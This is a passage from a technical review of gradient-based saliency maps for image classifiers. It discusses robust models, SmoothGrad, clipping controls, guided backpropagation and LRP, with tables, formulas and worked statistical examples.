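However, more stable maps were not consistently more accurate. Bansal and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad and scored the resulting maps in several ways. Localisation error measures how badly a map locates the main object. Deletion blanks out pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracks the class probability, which should fall quickly. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly.

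| Network | Similarity across settings | Localisation error (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, standard | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The robust models' maps were much steadier than the standard models' maps but located objects about equally well. They scored better on insertion and worse on deletion. Both scores use the network's own probabilities, so a difference may come from how a network responds to partly blank images rather than from the quality of its maps.

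Bansal and colleagues also found that smoothing can make a comparison by eye misleading. As they averaged over more noisy copies of the image, the standard ResNet-50's SmoothGrad map became more like the robust ResNet-50's unsmoothed gradient, with structural similarity up to about 1.4 times as high as before. Someone who saw only the smoothed map could mistake a vulnerable network for a robust one, a danger close to the one Ross and Doshi-Velez had described.

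### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, an alternative to adversarial training, makes a model robust by averaging its outputs over many noisy copies of an image. The average changes slowly as the image changes, so one can guarantee that the prediction stays the same within a certain distance of the image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether smoothed models also have perceptually aligned gradients.

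They judged alignment by starting from an image, taking 300 gradient steps to raise the score of a chosen class, and checking whether the result resembled that class, not whether the gradient itself resembled the photograph. The total change was limited to a length of 40, which is about a tenth of the brightness range per value if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image. The smoothed ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained network both produced recognisable features of the target class, while a standard network produced none. With more smoothing noise, the steps tended to produce one coherent object instead of scattered parts.

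At each step, Kaur and colleagues averaged the target logit's gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. This is the SmoothGrad formula. It is legitimate here because the model under study is itself smoothed, but the experiment can't separate the effect of robustness from the effect of averaging gradients. Using one noisy copy per step gave slightly less developed images. This isn't a full control, because fresh noise at each of the 300 steps still partly averages out. The underlying network had also trained on noisy images, and Smilkov and colleagues had already found that such training makes maps cleaner.

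In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out that researchers use the term "perceptually-aligned gradients" for three phenomena: gradients that highlight relevant features, gradients that can turn an image into another class, and the visual sharpness of SmoothGrad maps. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### The off-manifold explanation

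Srinivas and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the phenomena. Most possible grids of pixel values look like static. Natural images occupy a thin, curved region called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixels. A small change to a photograph can move it along the manifold, towards other plausible images, or off it, towards static.

The gradient can be split into the same two parts. Suppose u is a small random change with equal variance in all directions, and u_off is the part of it that leaves the manifold. Using the first-order approximation, the output's sensitivity to off-manifold changes, as a share of its total sensitivity, is

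E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≈ ‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖².

If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and length 1 off it, the off-manifold share of its squared length is 1/10. A model that hardly reacts to off-manifold changes must therefore have a gradient lying almost entirely along the manifold, and vice versa. Such a gradient points towards other plausible images, which would explain why it looks like part of one.

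Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can lose off-manifold sensitivity without becoming less accurate on natural images. Robust training should therefore reduce off-manifold sensitivity first.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit this account. They trained ResNet-18 networks with three robustness methods at many strengths and used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the manifold. As the strength increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. At even higher strengths, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

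To measure alignment, they compared each input gradient with the score from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable under the diffusion model. They made the comparison with LPIPS, which measures how similar two images are using another network's internal activations. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, excessively robust models also lost accuracy and alignment.

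A more robust model therefore doesn't always have better-aligned gradients. Of two robust models, the one with better-aligned gradients could be the more robust or the less robust, depending on which side of the peak they are on.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the explanation. They do not prove that robust training must produce off-manifold robustness, and the diffusion model's score is only a stand-in for the gradient of an ideal classifier. In addition, LPIPS is designed for ordinary images, so its results may depend on how the gradients are scaled.

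They also distinguish simple classification tasks from more varied ones. In a simple task such as telling cats from dogs on unrelated backgrounds, an ideal classifier's gradient lies only on the animal, because the background does not help to predict the class. In a dataset with many varied classes, the background can help, so even an ideal classifier's gradient need not single out the object. A saliency map that did single it out could be leaving out something the classifier uses.

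### Inversion gradients and perceptual manifolds in 2026

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) examines attacks that reconstruct faces from the training data of a face-recognition network. The attacker adjusts the output of an image generator until the network assigns it to a chosen person. The paper shows the loss gradients at two stages of such attacks for two people. The gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

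They normalised these heatmaps and warn that magnitudes are not comparable between networks. They also show that the visible structure does not reliably show how much a network leaks. The gradients of one privacy defence, NegLS, clearly traced facial features, yet the usual attack recovered the right person in 10.5 per cent of cases, and a modified attack did so in 69.2 per cent. Another defence, Trap-MID, had sparse gradients with much less facial structure, but the modified attacks still raised its leakage from 40.1 to 87.3 per cent.

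The results also depended on the evaluation network. A standard network recognised the right person in 43 per cent of the reconstructions from one adversarially trained network, while an adversarially trained evaluator did so in 90 per cent of the same images. LPIPS and other alignment measures that rely on a second network could similarly depend on which network is used.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the class's perceptual manifold. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9, then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072,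 compared with about 10 for natural images of a class by the same measure. Such a network confidently assigns to a class a vast number of images that no person would recognise as belonging to it.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional manifolds were more robust, but even the most robust ones had far more dimensions than natural images do. Samples agreed somewhat with human perception only in the most robust networks, and only for the few classes with the lowest dimensions. The threshold of 0.9 complicates the comparison because robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent. It therefore leaves out many ordinary photographs and selects images on which these networks are unusually confident.

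The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Smith and colleagues computed gradients at generated faces, while most of the other studies used photographs. A robust model's gradient can follow the contours of a photograph even though the model also confidently assigns static to the same class. A well-aligned map shows how the model responds near one image, and Salvatore and colleagues' results are a reason not to infer from it that the model has learned the concept as people understand it.

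### Why a noisy map can be faithful

A mathematical example from Tsipras and colleagues shows why alignment and faithfulness differ. Each input has one strong feature that matches the correct label, +1 or −1, 95 per cent of the time. It also has many weak features, each mostly noise with a slight lean towards the label. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. With 10,000 of them and a lean of 0.03, a classifier that uses only their average is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker can reverse the lean by shifting each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, which cuts accuracy to about 0.1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without this attack.

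Both classifiers are linear, so their gradients are their weights. The robust classifier's map has one bright point at the strong feature. The standard classifier's map is equally faint at all 10,000 weak features and blank at the strong one. Both maps are completely faithful, because each shows exactly what its classifier uses, although the first looks far more sensible. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar contrast in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard one gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the digit, while the robust one ignored them.

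Adversarial training can improve a map by changing the model, without making the gradient a better method of explanation. It is well established from measurements of edges, noise stability and similarity to a generator's score that the gradients of many robust models align better with images than those of standard models, up to a point. These measurements do not show that the aligned regions decide the prediction. A robust network that relied on a clearly visible background could have a clean, well-aligned map of that background. To find out whether a map points to the deciding feature, researchers need tests in which they plant that feature themselves.

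## A comparison of two robust models repeated on raw gradients

Most of the comparisons so far are between a robust model and a standard one, whose gradients differ visibly. Two robust models are harder to tell apart by eye. Liu and JaJa claimed that the loss gradients of their robust model aligned better with the images than those of a model from ordinary adversarial training. They supported the claim with a score, then recalculated it without clipping the maps. The work first appeared in 2018, and they published a revised version in 2019 at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

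### Attention and feature regularisation

Both models are ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The baseline uses Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Liu and JaJa's model adds an attention module and a penalty during training.

A convolutional network computes a list of features at each position of a grid laid over the image. An ordinary ResNet averages these lists, giving every position the same weight. The attention module uses a small extra network to compare the features l_n at position n with a summary of the whole image, which gives a score c_n. It then turns the scores into weights and adds up the features:

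w_n = exp(c_n) / Σ_m exp(c_m),  h = Σ_n w_n l_n

Three positions with scores of 2, 0 and 0 would get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The last layer uses h to classify the image.

Attention probably affects the gradient directly. The derivative of h with respect to l_n is w_n, plus a term for how l_n affects the weights. If that term is small, a position with a weight of 0.11 passes back about a seventh as much gradient as one with a weight of 0.79. Background that gets little attention should then be faint in the map, regardless of how the map is displayed.

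The penalty, which Liu and JaJa call feature regularisation, compares the features of an image x with those of its attacked version x′:

loss = L(x′, y) + λ‖G(x) − G(x′)‖

Here L is the cross-entropy, G gives the features just before the last layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the network to extract nearly the same features from both images.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a five-step PGD attack |
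|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 80.79% | 49.89% |
| With feature regularisation | 79.52% | 52.35% |
| With attention | 82.71% | 51.06% |
| With both | 81.86% | 52.50% |

The full model is therefore about 1 point more accurate than the baseline on ordinary images and 2.6 points more accurate under attack.

### Recognising the class from the map

Liu and JaJa first compared pictures of the loss gradients, using the same three-standard-deviation rule as Tsipras and colleagues. They found both models' maps highly interpretable but thought their own model's maps had cleaner backgrounds. In a photograph of a car, for instance, the baseline had large gradients on some background text, and their model had much weaker ones there.

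Since such judgements are subjective, they proposed a measure. They took a ResNet trained only on natural CIFAR-10 photographs, which classified 88.79 per cent of test photographs correctly. They gave it the gradient maps in place of photographs and counted how often it predicted the class of the original photograph. They reasoned that the classifier would recognise more features in a map that aligned better with its photograph. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent.

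| Model | Clipped, training images | Clipped, test images | Unclipped, training images | Unclipped, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.10% | 26.78% | 28.60% | 28.72% |
| Attention and regularisation | 30.11% | 30.32% | 31.46% | 31.59% |
| Gap in points | 3.01 | 3.54 | 2.86 | 2.87 |

The new model scores higher in all four comparisons. Without clipping, every score rises by 1.3 to 1.9 points, and the gap on test images narrows from 3.54 to 2.87 points. Liu and JaJa do not explain the rise. Clipping usually makes maps easier for people to read, so it evidently affects this classifier differently from human readers.

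Each model's training and test scores are nearly equal, even though the classifier and both robust models had trained on the training photographs. Training on particular photographs therefore doesn't seem to have improved the scores on them.

### Sampling error

The scores would vary a little with a different set of test images. For a true rate p and n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 0.46 percentage points for a score of 30.32 per cent on 10,000 images. The other three test scores have standard errors between 0.44 and 0.46 points.

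The choice of test images is very unlikely to explain the new model's lead. If the two models' scores were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 0.65 points, and the gap would be 5.5 times its standard error with clipping and 4.4 times without. The scores are not independent, because both models' maps come from the same photographs. In the least favourable case, where the classifier never got the same photograph right for both models, the standard error of the unclipped gap would be 0.78 points, still less than a third of the gap.

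The narrowing of the gap is less certain. It is 0.67 points, or 67 images in 10,000. Treating all four test scores as independent gives it a standard error of 0.91 points, but this overstates the uncertainty because the clipped and unclipped maps come from the same gradients. The actual standard error depends on how many maps changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, when Liu and JaJa removed the clipping, and they report only the totals. If a tenth of each model's maps changed, independently for the two models, the standard error would be about 0.45 points and the narrowing could easily be chance. If only the smallest possible number changed (194 for the baseline and 127 for the new model), the standard error would be about 0.18 points and the narrowing would be clear.

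On the 50,000 training images, the gap narrows by 0.15 points. This suggests that clipping had little effect on the difference between the models.

### What the control establishes

Clipping could have produced the ranking, as the earlier example of maps A and B shows. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that training against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount makes gradients sparse, with most values near zero and a few much larger. Clipping reduces those large values, so it could affect two robust models differently if one had sparser gradients.

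*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls a consistent normalisation strategy essential for fair comparisons between methods. Liu and JaJa clipped both models' maps by the same rule, but a consistent rule can still favour one model. The new model kept its lead when the measurement was repeated without clipping, so clipping did not create the ranking.

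The control shows much less about rescaling, because Liu and JaJa do not say whether they rescaled the unclipped maps. If they rescaled each map using its own minimum and maximum, the control removed only clipping, and each map's range depended on the outliers that clipping would have limited. If they did not rescale the maps, the classifier may have received nearly uniform images, and a model could have scored higher only because its gradients were larger.

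Some classifiers first subtract each image's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This cancels any change of the form ax + b with a positive a, so rescaling a map wouldn't change its score. A sentence on how the classifier prepares its input would show whether that is the case here.

Differences between training runs are another possible explanation. Liu and JaJa give one score per model in each condition, and the standard errors above reflect only the choice of images. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) found that class-score gradients vary considerably with random factors in training, such as the initial weights. Even SmoothGrad and integrated gradients could highlight qualitatively different features after retraining.

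Averages over a whole dataset may vary less between training runs than single maps do. Lunk and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 models with five random seeds, and the average size and sparsity of the gradients hardly differed between seeds. Liu and JaJa's score is also an average, so the gap between their two models could well remain after retraining. A gap of 2.87 points would be far too large to be chance if the standard deviation between runs were 0.3 points, but unremarkable if it were 1.5 points.

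The result may also depend on the classifier. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet networks on photographs with the colours reversed, and on others with the textures replaced but the outlines kept.

| ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs | Colours reversed | Textures replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.8% | 32.4% | 6.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 71.5% | 23.3% | 11.1% |

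A gradient map has strange colours and little natural texture, so a standard classifier may fail on a map whose outlines a person would recognise at once. An adversarially trained classifier might score the maps differently and even change which of the two models ranks higher. The choice of evaluation network also made a large difference in the face-reconstruction study by Smith and colleagues.

### Recognition is not faithfulness

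A method that ignored the model and returned the photograph as its saliency map would score 88.79 per cent on test images, almost three times the highest score in the table, even though the map would contain no information about the model. An edge detector might also score well. This problem could affect real methods, since some modified gradient methods partly reconstruct the image.

A faithful map can also score badly. If a network identified cars only by their wheels, a faithful map would show little besides wheels, and the classifier might not recognise a car. Adding the rest of the car would make the map less faithful but could raise its score.

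A high score doesn't even guarantee that a map resembles its own photograph. The loss gradient depends on the correct label, so it can carry information about the class that does not come from the image. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where each logit is z_i = w_i·x and

∇L = Σ_i (y_i − t_i) w_i.

The photograph x affects this map only through the probabilities y. The correct class c has the coefficient −(1 − y_c), so the map always contains a negative multiple of w_c, the weights for that class, mixed with the weights for the other classes. If the evaluating classifier could recognise a car from the negated car weights, it could label the maps of many cars correctly even though no map showed the specific car in its photograph.

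Although the gradient in a deep network does depend on the details of the photograph, the score doesn't distinguish an outline of the particular car in the photograph from a pattern typical of cars. The edge correlation that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used tests this more directly, because it compares each map with its own photograph.

The sign of the gradient could also change the score considerably. The loss gradient shows which changes would increase the loss, and reversing its sign shows which would reduce it. A person would probably judge both versions equally well aligned, because they have the same outlines. But their colours are opposite, and reversing the colours of photographs greatly reduces the accuracy of standard networks.

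Liu and JaJa describe their model as "almost ideally aligned" with the salient features of the data, and conclude that its gradient maps "align perfectly" with those features. On unclipped test maps, the new model's score is about 27 per cent of the way from guessing to the classifier's accuracy on photographs, compared with about 24 per cent for the baseline. These scores support a modest improvement over the baseline, but not near-perfect alignment. They don't prove that the alignment is poor either, because the classifier may not be a good way to evaluate maps.

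Liu and JaJa also take the gradient results as further proof that their model relies heavily on robust features, but a recognition score can't establish that. The scores also can't show whether attention or regularisation made the difference, because Liu and JaJa tested the two additions separately for accuracy but not for the recognisability of the maps.

### Clipping in later studies of robust models

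Few later papers on robust models appear to report the same result with and without clipping. Some use measurements that clipping hardly affects, while others show only processed pictures.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, warned that a map can look meaningful without accurately describing the network. They capped the lowest and highest 0.5 per cent of values when displaying maps, but their measurements used the gradients only to rank the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. In the first test, they replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant value, starting with the highest-ranked ones, then trained new networks on the altered images and recorded how far accuracy fell. In the second, they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking should preserve accuracy. They compared both results with those of a random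 ranking.

Capping and rescaling hardly affect a ranking, so a raw-gradient control would add little here. Stronger attacks during training generally went with better scores on both tests, except for the plain loss gradient in the second test when networks were trained against attacks with a limit on total length. Both tests use new networks, so the results show which pixels are useful for learning the classes, and only indirectly which pixels the original network used.

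In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether following the loss gradient keeps an image close to natural images, measured by how well an image generator could reproduce the attacked image. They used only attacks that limit the total length of the change to the image, which preserve the gradient's direction, because attacks that limit the change to each pixel clip the gradient. The attacked images stayed closer to natural ones when the network was robust, which agrees with the off-manifold explanation of Srinivas and colleagues.

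*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) relies more on how its maps are displayed. It compares robust models for skin lesions trained with attacks of different strengths. Every map shows the sum of the absolute gradient values across the colour channels, capped at the 99th percentile and rescaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers marked the maps they found most coherent and saw noise begin to appear with the strongest attacks. That noise may be a real feature of the gradient, but rescaling each map would also have made weak noise more visible if the gradient became fainter overall. We can't tell which happened from the processed maps.

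Lunk and colleagues measured the gradients numerically. One of their measures of sparsity is the share of derivatives whose size falls below a fixed threshold. This partly measures magnitude, because dividing a whole gradient by 50 puts more of its values below the threshold without changing the pattern. They also used Hoyer sparsity, which for a gradient g with n values is

(√n − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√n − 1),

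where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm and ‖g‖₂ is the length of the vector. It is 0 when all values are equally large and 1 when only one differs from zero, and multiplying the gradient by a constant doesn't change it. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the strength of the attacks used in training, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, so the smaller size of robust gradients can't be the whole explanation. Training against attacks with a limit on total length did not increase it.

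Clipping would strongly affect this measure. Clipping Map A from the earlier example at three standard deviations lowers its Hoyer sparsity from 0.57 to 0.04. Anyone who calculated sparsity from clipped maps could miss most of the effect.

Lunk and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the sparsity. They studied a method closely related to adversarial training in networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. They proved that training approaches a classifier with the lowest possible average loss as the data and the network grow and the attack limit shrinks at suitable rates. Among such classifiers, training favours one with low complexity and a small average L1 norm of the gradient. Penalties on an L1 norm tend to set many values to zero. Liu and JaJa trained both of their models against attacks with a limit on each pixel, the kind this argument covers, although their networks are much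 deeper.

### Other meanings of "raw gradient"

Readers looking for raw-gradient controls in other papers can't rely on the word "raw". Liu and JaJa use it both for the maps they clipped and rescaled for display and for the unclipped maps in their control.

In an appendix, Itazuri and colleagues use "raw gradients" to mean maps that they did not multiply by the input. They note that researchers often multiply a greyscale version of the gradient by the image to make it easier to read, and they skipped this step because the gradient's colours may also be informative. They applied the term to five methods, including SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, so a "raw" map can be an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image, or can come from a backward pass that discards negative gradients.

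For integrated gradients, leaving out the multiplication also changes what the scores mean. In the earlier one-variable example, the score would be 0.5, no longer equal to the full change of 1 in the output.

Itazuri and colleagues' main conclusion is that adversarially trained networks respond to larger structures and less to fine texture. They checked this by testing the networks themselves, and did not compare maps with and without the multiplication. They applied a median filter, which removes weak edges and fine detail but keeps strong outlines, up to five times to each photograph. With repeated filtering, the adversarially trained networks became more accurate than the standard ones. A Gaussian blur, which softens strong and weak edges alike, lowered the accuracy of both and left the standard networks ahead. The results with replaced textures also support the conclusion. These tests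 involve no saliency maps, so the choice of display cannot have produced the differences.

They also argued that researchers should compare a map with a suitable baseline instead of judging it alone. They found that almost every method produced interpretable maps for networks with random weights. They attributed this to the local connections of convolutional networks, which preserve much of an image's layout even before training. A similar baseline would be useful for Liu and JaJa's models, which differ in architecture as well as training. Scoring the maps of untrained networks with and without the attention module would show how much of the gap comes from the architecture alone.

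## Discarding negative gradients in the backward pass: guided backpropagation

Clipping, rescaling and taking absolute values all modify a gradient after it has been computed. Guided backpropagation changes the computation at every ReLU, so the raw gradient can't be recovered from the finished map. Its maps look much cleaner than raw gradients, and researchers still use them, for example on heart recordings in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025). However, theory and experiments suggest that much of what these maps show is a partial copy of the input image.

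### Three rules for a ReLU

Guided backpropagation is based on an earlier method called DeconvNet. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see which pattern in an image had made a unit deep inside a network respond. (A unit is one of the numbers a layer computes.) They kept that unit's value, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse down to the pixels. To reverse max-pooling, they recorded which position had held the largest value in each window and sent the signal back there. At each ReLU, they set negative values of the returning signal to zero. They reasoned that a layer's output is never negative after a ReLU, so a reconstruction of it shouldn't be either.

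In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network without max-pooling and found that DeconvNet no longer gave sharp images for the network's higher layers. They therefore combined DeconvNet's rule with the ordinary backpropagation rule and called the result guided backpropagation.

Let a be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and g the gradient that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. The last column shows what each method passes down through four ReLUs with a = (2, −1, 3, −2) and g = (−4, 5, 1, −3).

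| Method | Passes g down if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | a > 0 | (−4, 0, 1, 0) |
| DeconvNet | g > 0 | (0, 5, 1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | a > 0 and g > 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

Only the first rule gives a derivative. Springenberg and colleagues discarded negative gradients because these come from units that reduce the activation being visualised.

Discarding negative gradients can reverse the apparent effect of a pixel. Suppose a pixel with a positive value x feeds two ReLUs, each of which outputs x, and the logit is 2 times the first output minus 3 times the second. The true derivative is 2 − 3 = −1, so brightening the pixel lowers the logit. Guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives the pixel a score of +2.

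### Why a random network returns the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, asked how such maps relate to a network's decisions. They began with a network that had learned nothing. It has an input layer, one convolution layer with a ReLU, and a final layer that computes the logits:

f_k(x) = Σ_i Σ_j v_ijk · ReLU(w_i · p_j)

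Here p_j is the j-th patch of the image, w_i is the i-th filter (or kernel), and v_ijk is the weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k. Nie and colleagues drew all the weights independently from a zero-mean Gaussian.

To build a map for class k, each method computes a weighted sum of filters for every patch and puts it back at the patch's position. The methods differ in which filters they include:

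- The raw gradient includes the filters that are active at the patch, meaning those with w_i · p_j > 0, whether v_ijk is positive or negative.
- DeconvNet includes the filters with a positive v_ijk, whether they are active or not.
- Guided backpropagation includes only active filters with a positive v_ijk.

A two-pixel patch, (1, 0), shows the effect. The filters are (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and each occurs twice, once with v = +1 and once with v = −1. The filters (1, 2) and (1, −2) are active.

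| Method | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (1, 2) − (1, 2) + (1, −2) − (1, −2) | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | (1, 2) + (1, −2) + (−1, 2) + (−1, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 2) + (1, −2) | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns a multiple of the patch. It would return exactly the same result for another class with the opposite sign for every v.

Filters in a random network don't form such neat pairs, but their averages behave in the same way when there are many of them. All the filters active at a patch point to the patch's side, and their sideways components cancel. If c is the standard deviation of the weights and inactive filters count as zero, the average filter is

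(c / √(2π)) · p_j / ‖p_j‖,

which points in the direction of the patch. The positive parts of the weights v also have a positive average, c/√(2π). Because v and w are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so each sum is close to a multiple of its own patch. Putting the overlapping patches back in place approximately gives the image, and nothing in the result depends on the class k.

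The formula divides each patch by its length, which should make faint patches relatively stronger. Nie and colleagues obtain the image itself by assuming that all patches have about the same length.

For the raw gradient, positive and negative values of v are equally likely. Each sum therefore adds many random terms that average zero, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian noise. The same happens with DeconvNet, because active and inactive filters together average zero.

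### Why small filters matter

The argument requires enough filters for the averages to converge. According to Nie and colleagues, the number needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to m/ε², where m is the number of values in a filter. For a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image, m is 27, so an error of 0.1 gives 27/0.01 = 2,700. For a unit connected to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image, m is 150,528, and the same error gives about 15 million filters. The formula leaves out other factors, so comparing the two results is more informative than either number alone.

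Their experiments support this. With 256 random 7 × 7 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture of a tabby cat from a photograph, while the raw gradient and DeconvNet produced noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller photograph, guided backpropagation produced a worse picture than in a convolutional network with 64 filters.

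### Pooling makes DeconvNet similar

DeconvNet produces noise in the simple network because it includes inactive filters. Max-pooling removes most of them. After a ReLU, inactive positions are zero and active ones are positive, so the largest value in a pooling window is nearly always at an active position. The backward pass sends the signal only to that position, which has almost the same effect as the condition a > 0 in guided backpropagation.

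When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat. This fits the finding of Springenberg and colleagues that DeconvNet worked poorly without pooling. DeconvNet with max-pooling still doesn't exactly match guided backpropagation, because pooling discards some active positions that have a larger neighbour, and some pooling windows contain only zeros. Nie and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may cause the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet maps.

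The same argument applies to deep random networks, because the signal that reaches the first layer from the layers above still behaves like independent random numbers with a mean of zero. In a random VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced fine details of the photograph.

### Changing the class in a trained VGG-16

Nie and colleagues then used a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet to compute maps of the cat photograph for the highest logit and for several others chosen at random. The raw-gradient map changed greatly from one class to another, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

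They repeated the comparison on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, choosing two random classes for each and measuring the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the raw gradient than for the other two methods, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. A small distance can show that a map does not depend on the class, but a large distance does not prove that a map is right, because two samples of noise unrelated to the network would also be far apart.

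In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The raw map changed considerably, while the guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. This is what one would expect of a method that copies the image, since the two photographs look almost identical to a person.

The proof for random weights does not carry over directly to trained ones. Trained filters respond only to certain patterns, and many in the first layer detect edges. Patches without a matching pattern activate few filters, so they disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues therefore describe guided backpropagation in a trained network as partial image recovery, which keeps outlines and removes some of the background.

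To explain why the class still makes little difference, they compared two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The two units' incoming weights had very similar histograms, and they infer from this that every unit in that layer sends back nearly the same picture. This is the weakest step in the argument, because two units can have the same histogram of weights with the large weights on different features.

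Nie and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps for networks with trained weights up to a chosen layer and random weights after it. As more convolutional layers had trained weights, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once all the convolutional layers had them, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. The fully connected layers turn the detected features into class scores, so the map shows little about how the network chooses between classes. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey give guided backpropagation as the example of a modified backward rule that fails sanity checks.

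### Why many other backward rules lose the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found the same problem in many other methods. Several are variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a class's logit and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. A common version, the z⁺ rule, divides a unit's score in proportion to the positive contributions it received and ignores the negative ones.

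Passing a score back through one layer then multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the starting vector affects only the size or sign of the result.

For example, suppose each layer sends 70 per cent of the first unit's score to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second. Suppose it also sends 40 per cent of the second unit's score to the first unit below and 60 per cent to the second. The table compares the results when the whole score starts in the first unit with those when it starts in the second.

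| Layers passed | Start at (1, 0) | Start at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.57, 0.43) |

After five layers, the result of the backward pass hardly depends on its starting point. In a classifier, the choice of class determines that starting point, so a map made this way hardly depends on which class was chosen.

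Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect, using 200 images per network. They sent pairs of random signals back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and measured how closely the directions of the two signals matched. For most modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random one. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that lost information from the later layers, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

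Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and the related method RectGrad also lost information from later layers. The theorem does not explain why, because these methods apply a threshold to the backward signal itself, so the backward pass is no longer a fixed product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues say their results for these methods agree with Nie and colleagues' analysis.

There were two clear exceptions:

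- DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back differences from a reference input. It separates positive and negative contributions but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT lost the later layers too.
- The basic LRP rule keeps positive and negative contributions together. In networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, it equals the gradient multiplied by the input.

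Another version of LRP, which gives negative contributions a large weight, lost less information in VGG-16 but produced noisier maps. Negative values thus help preserve information about the class, although discarding them makes a map easier to read. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients avoid this loss of information because they average true gradients.

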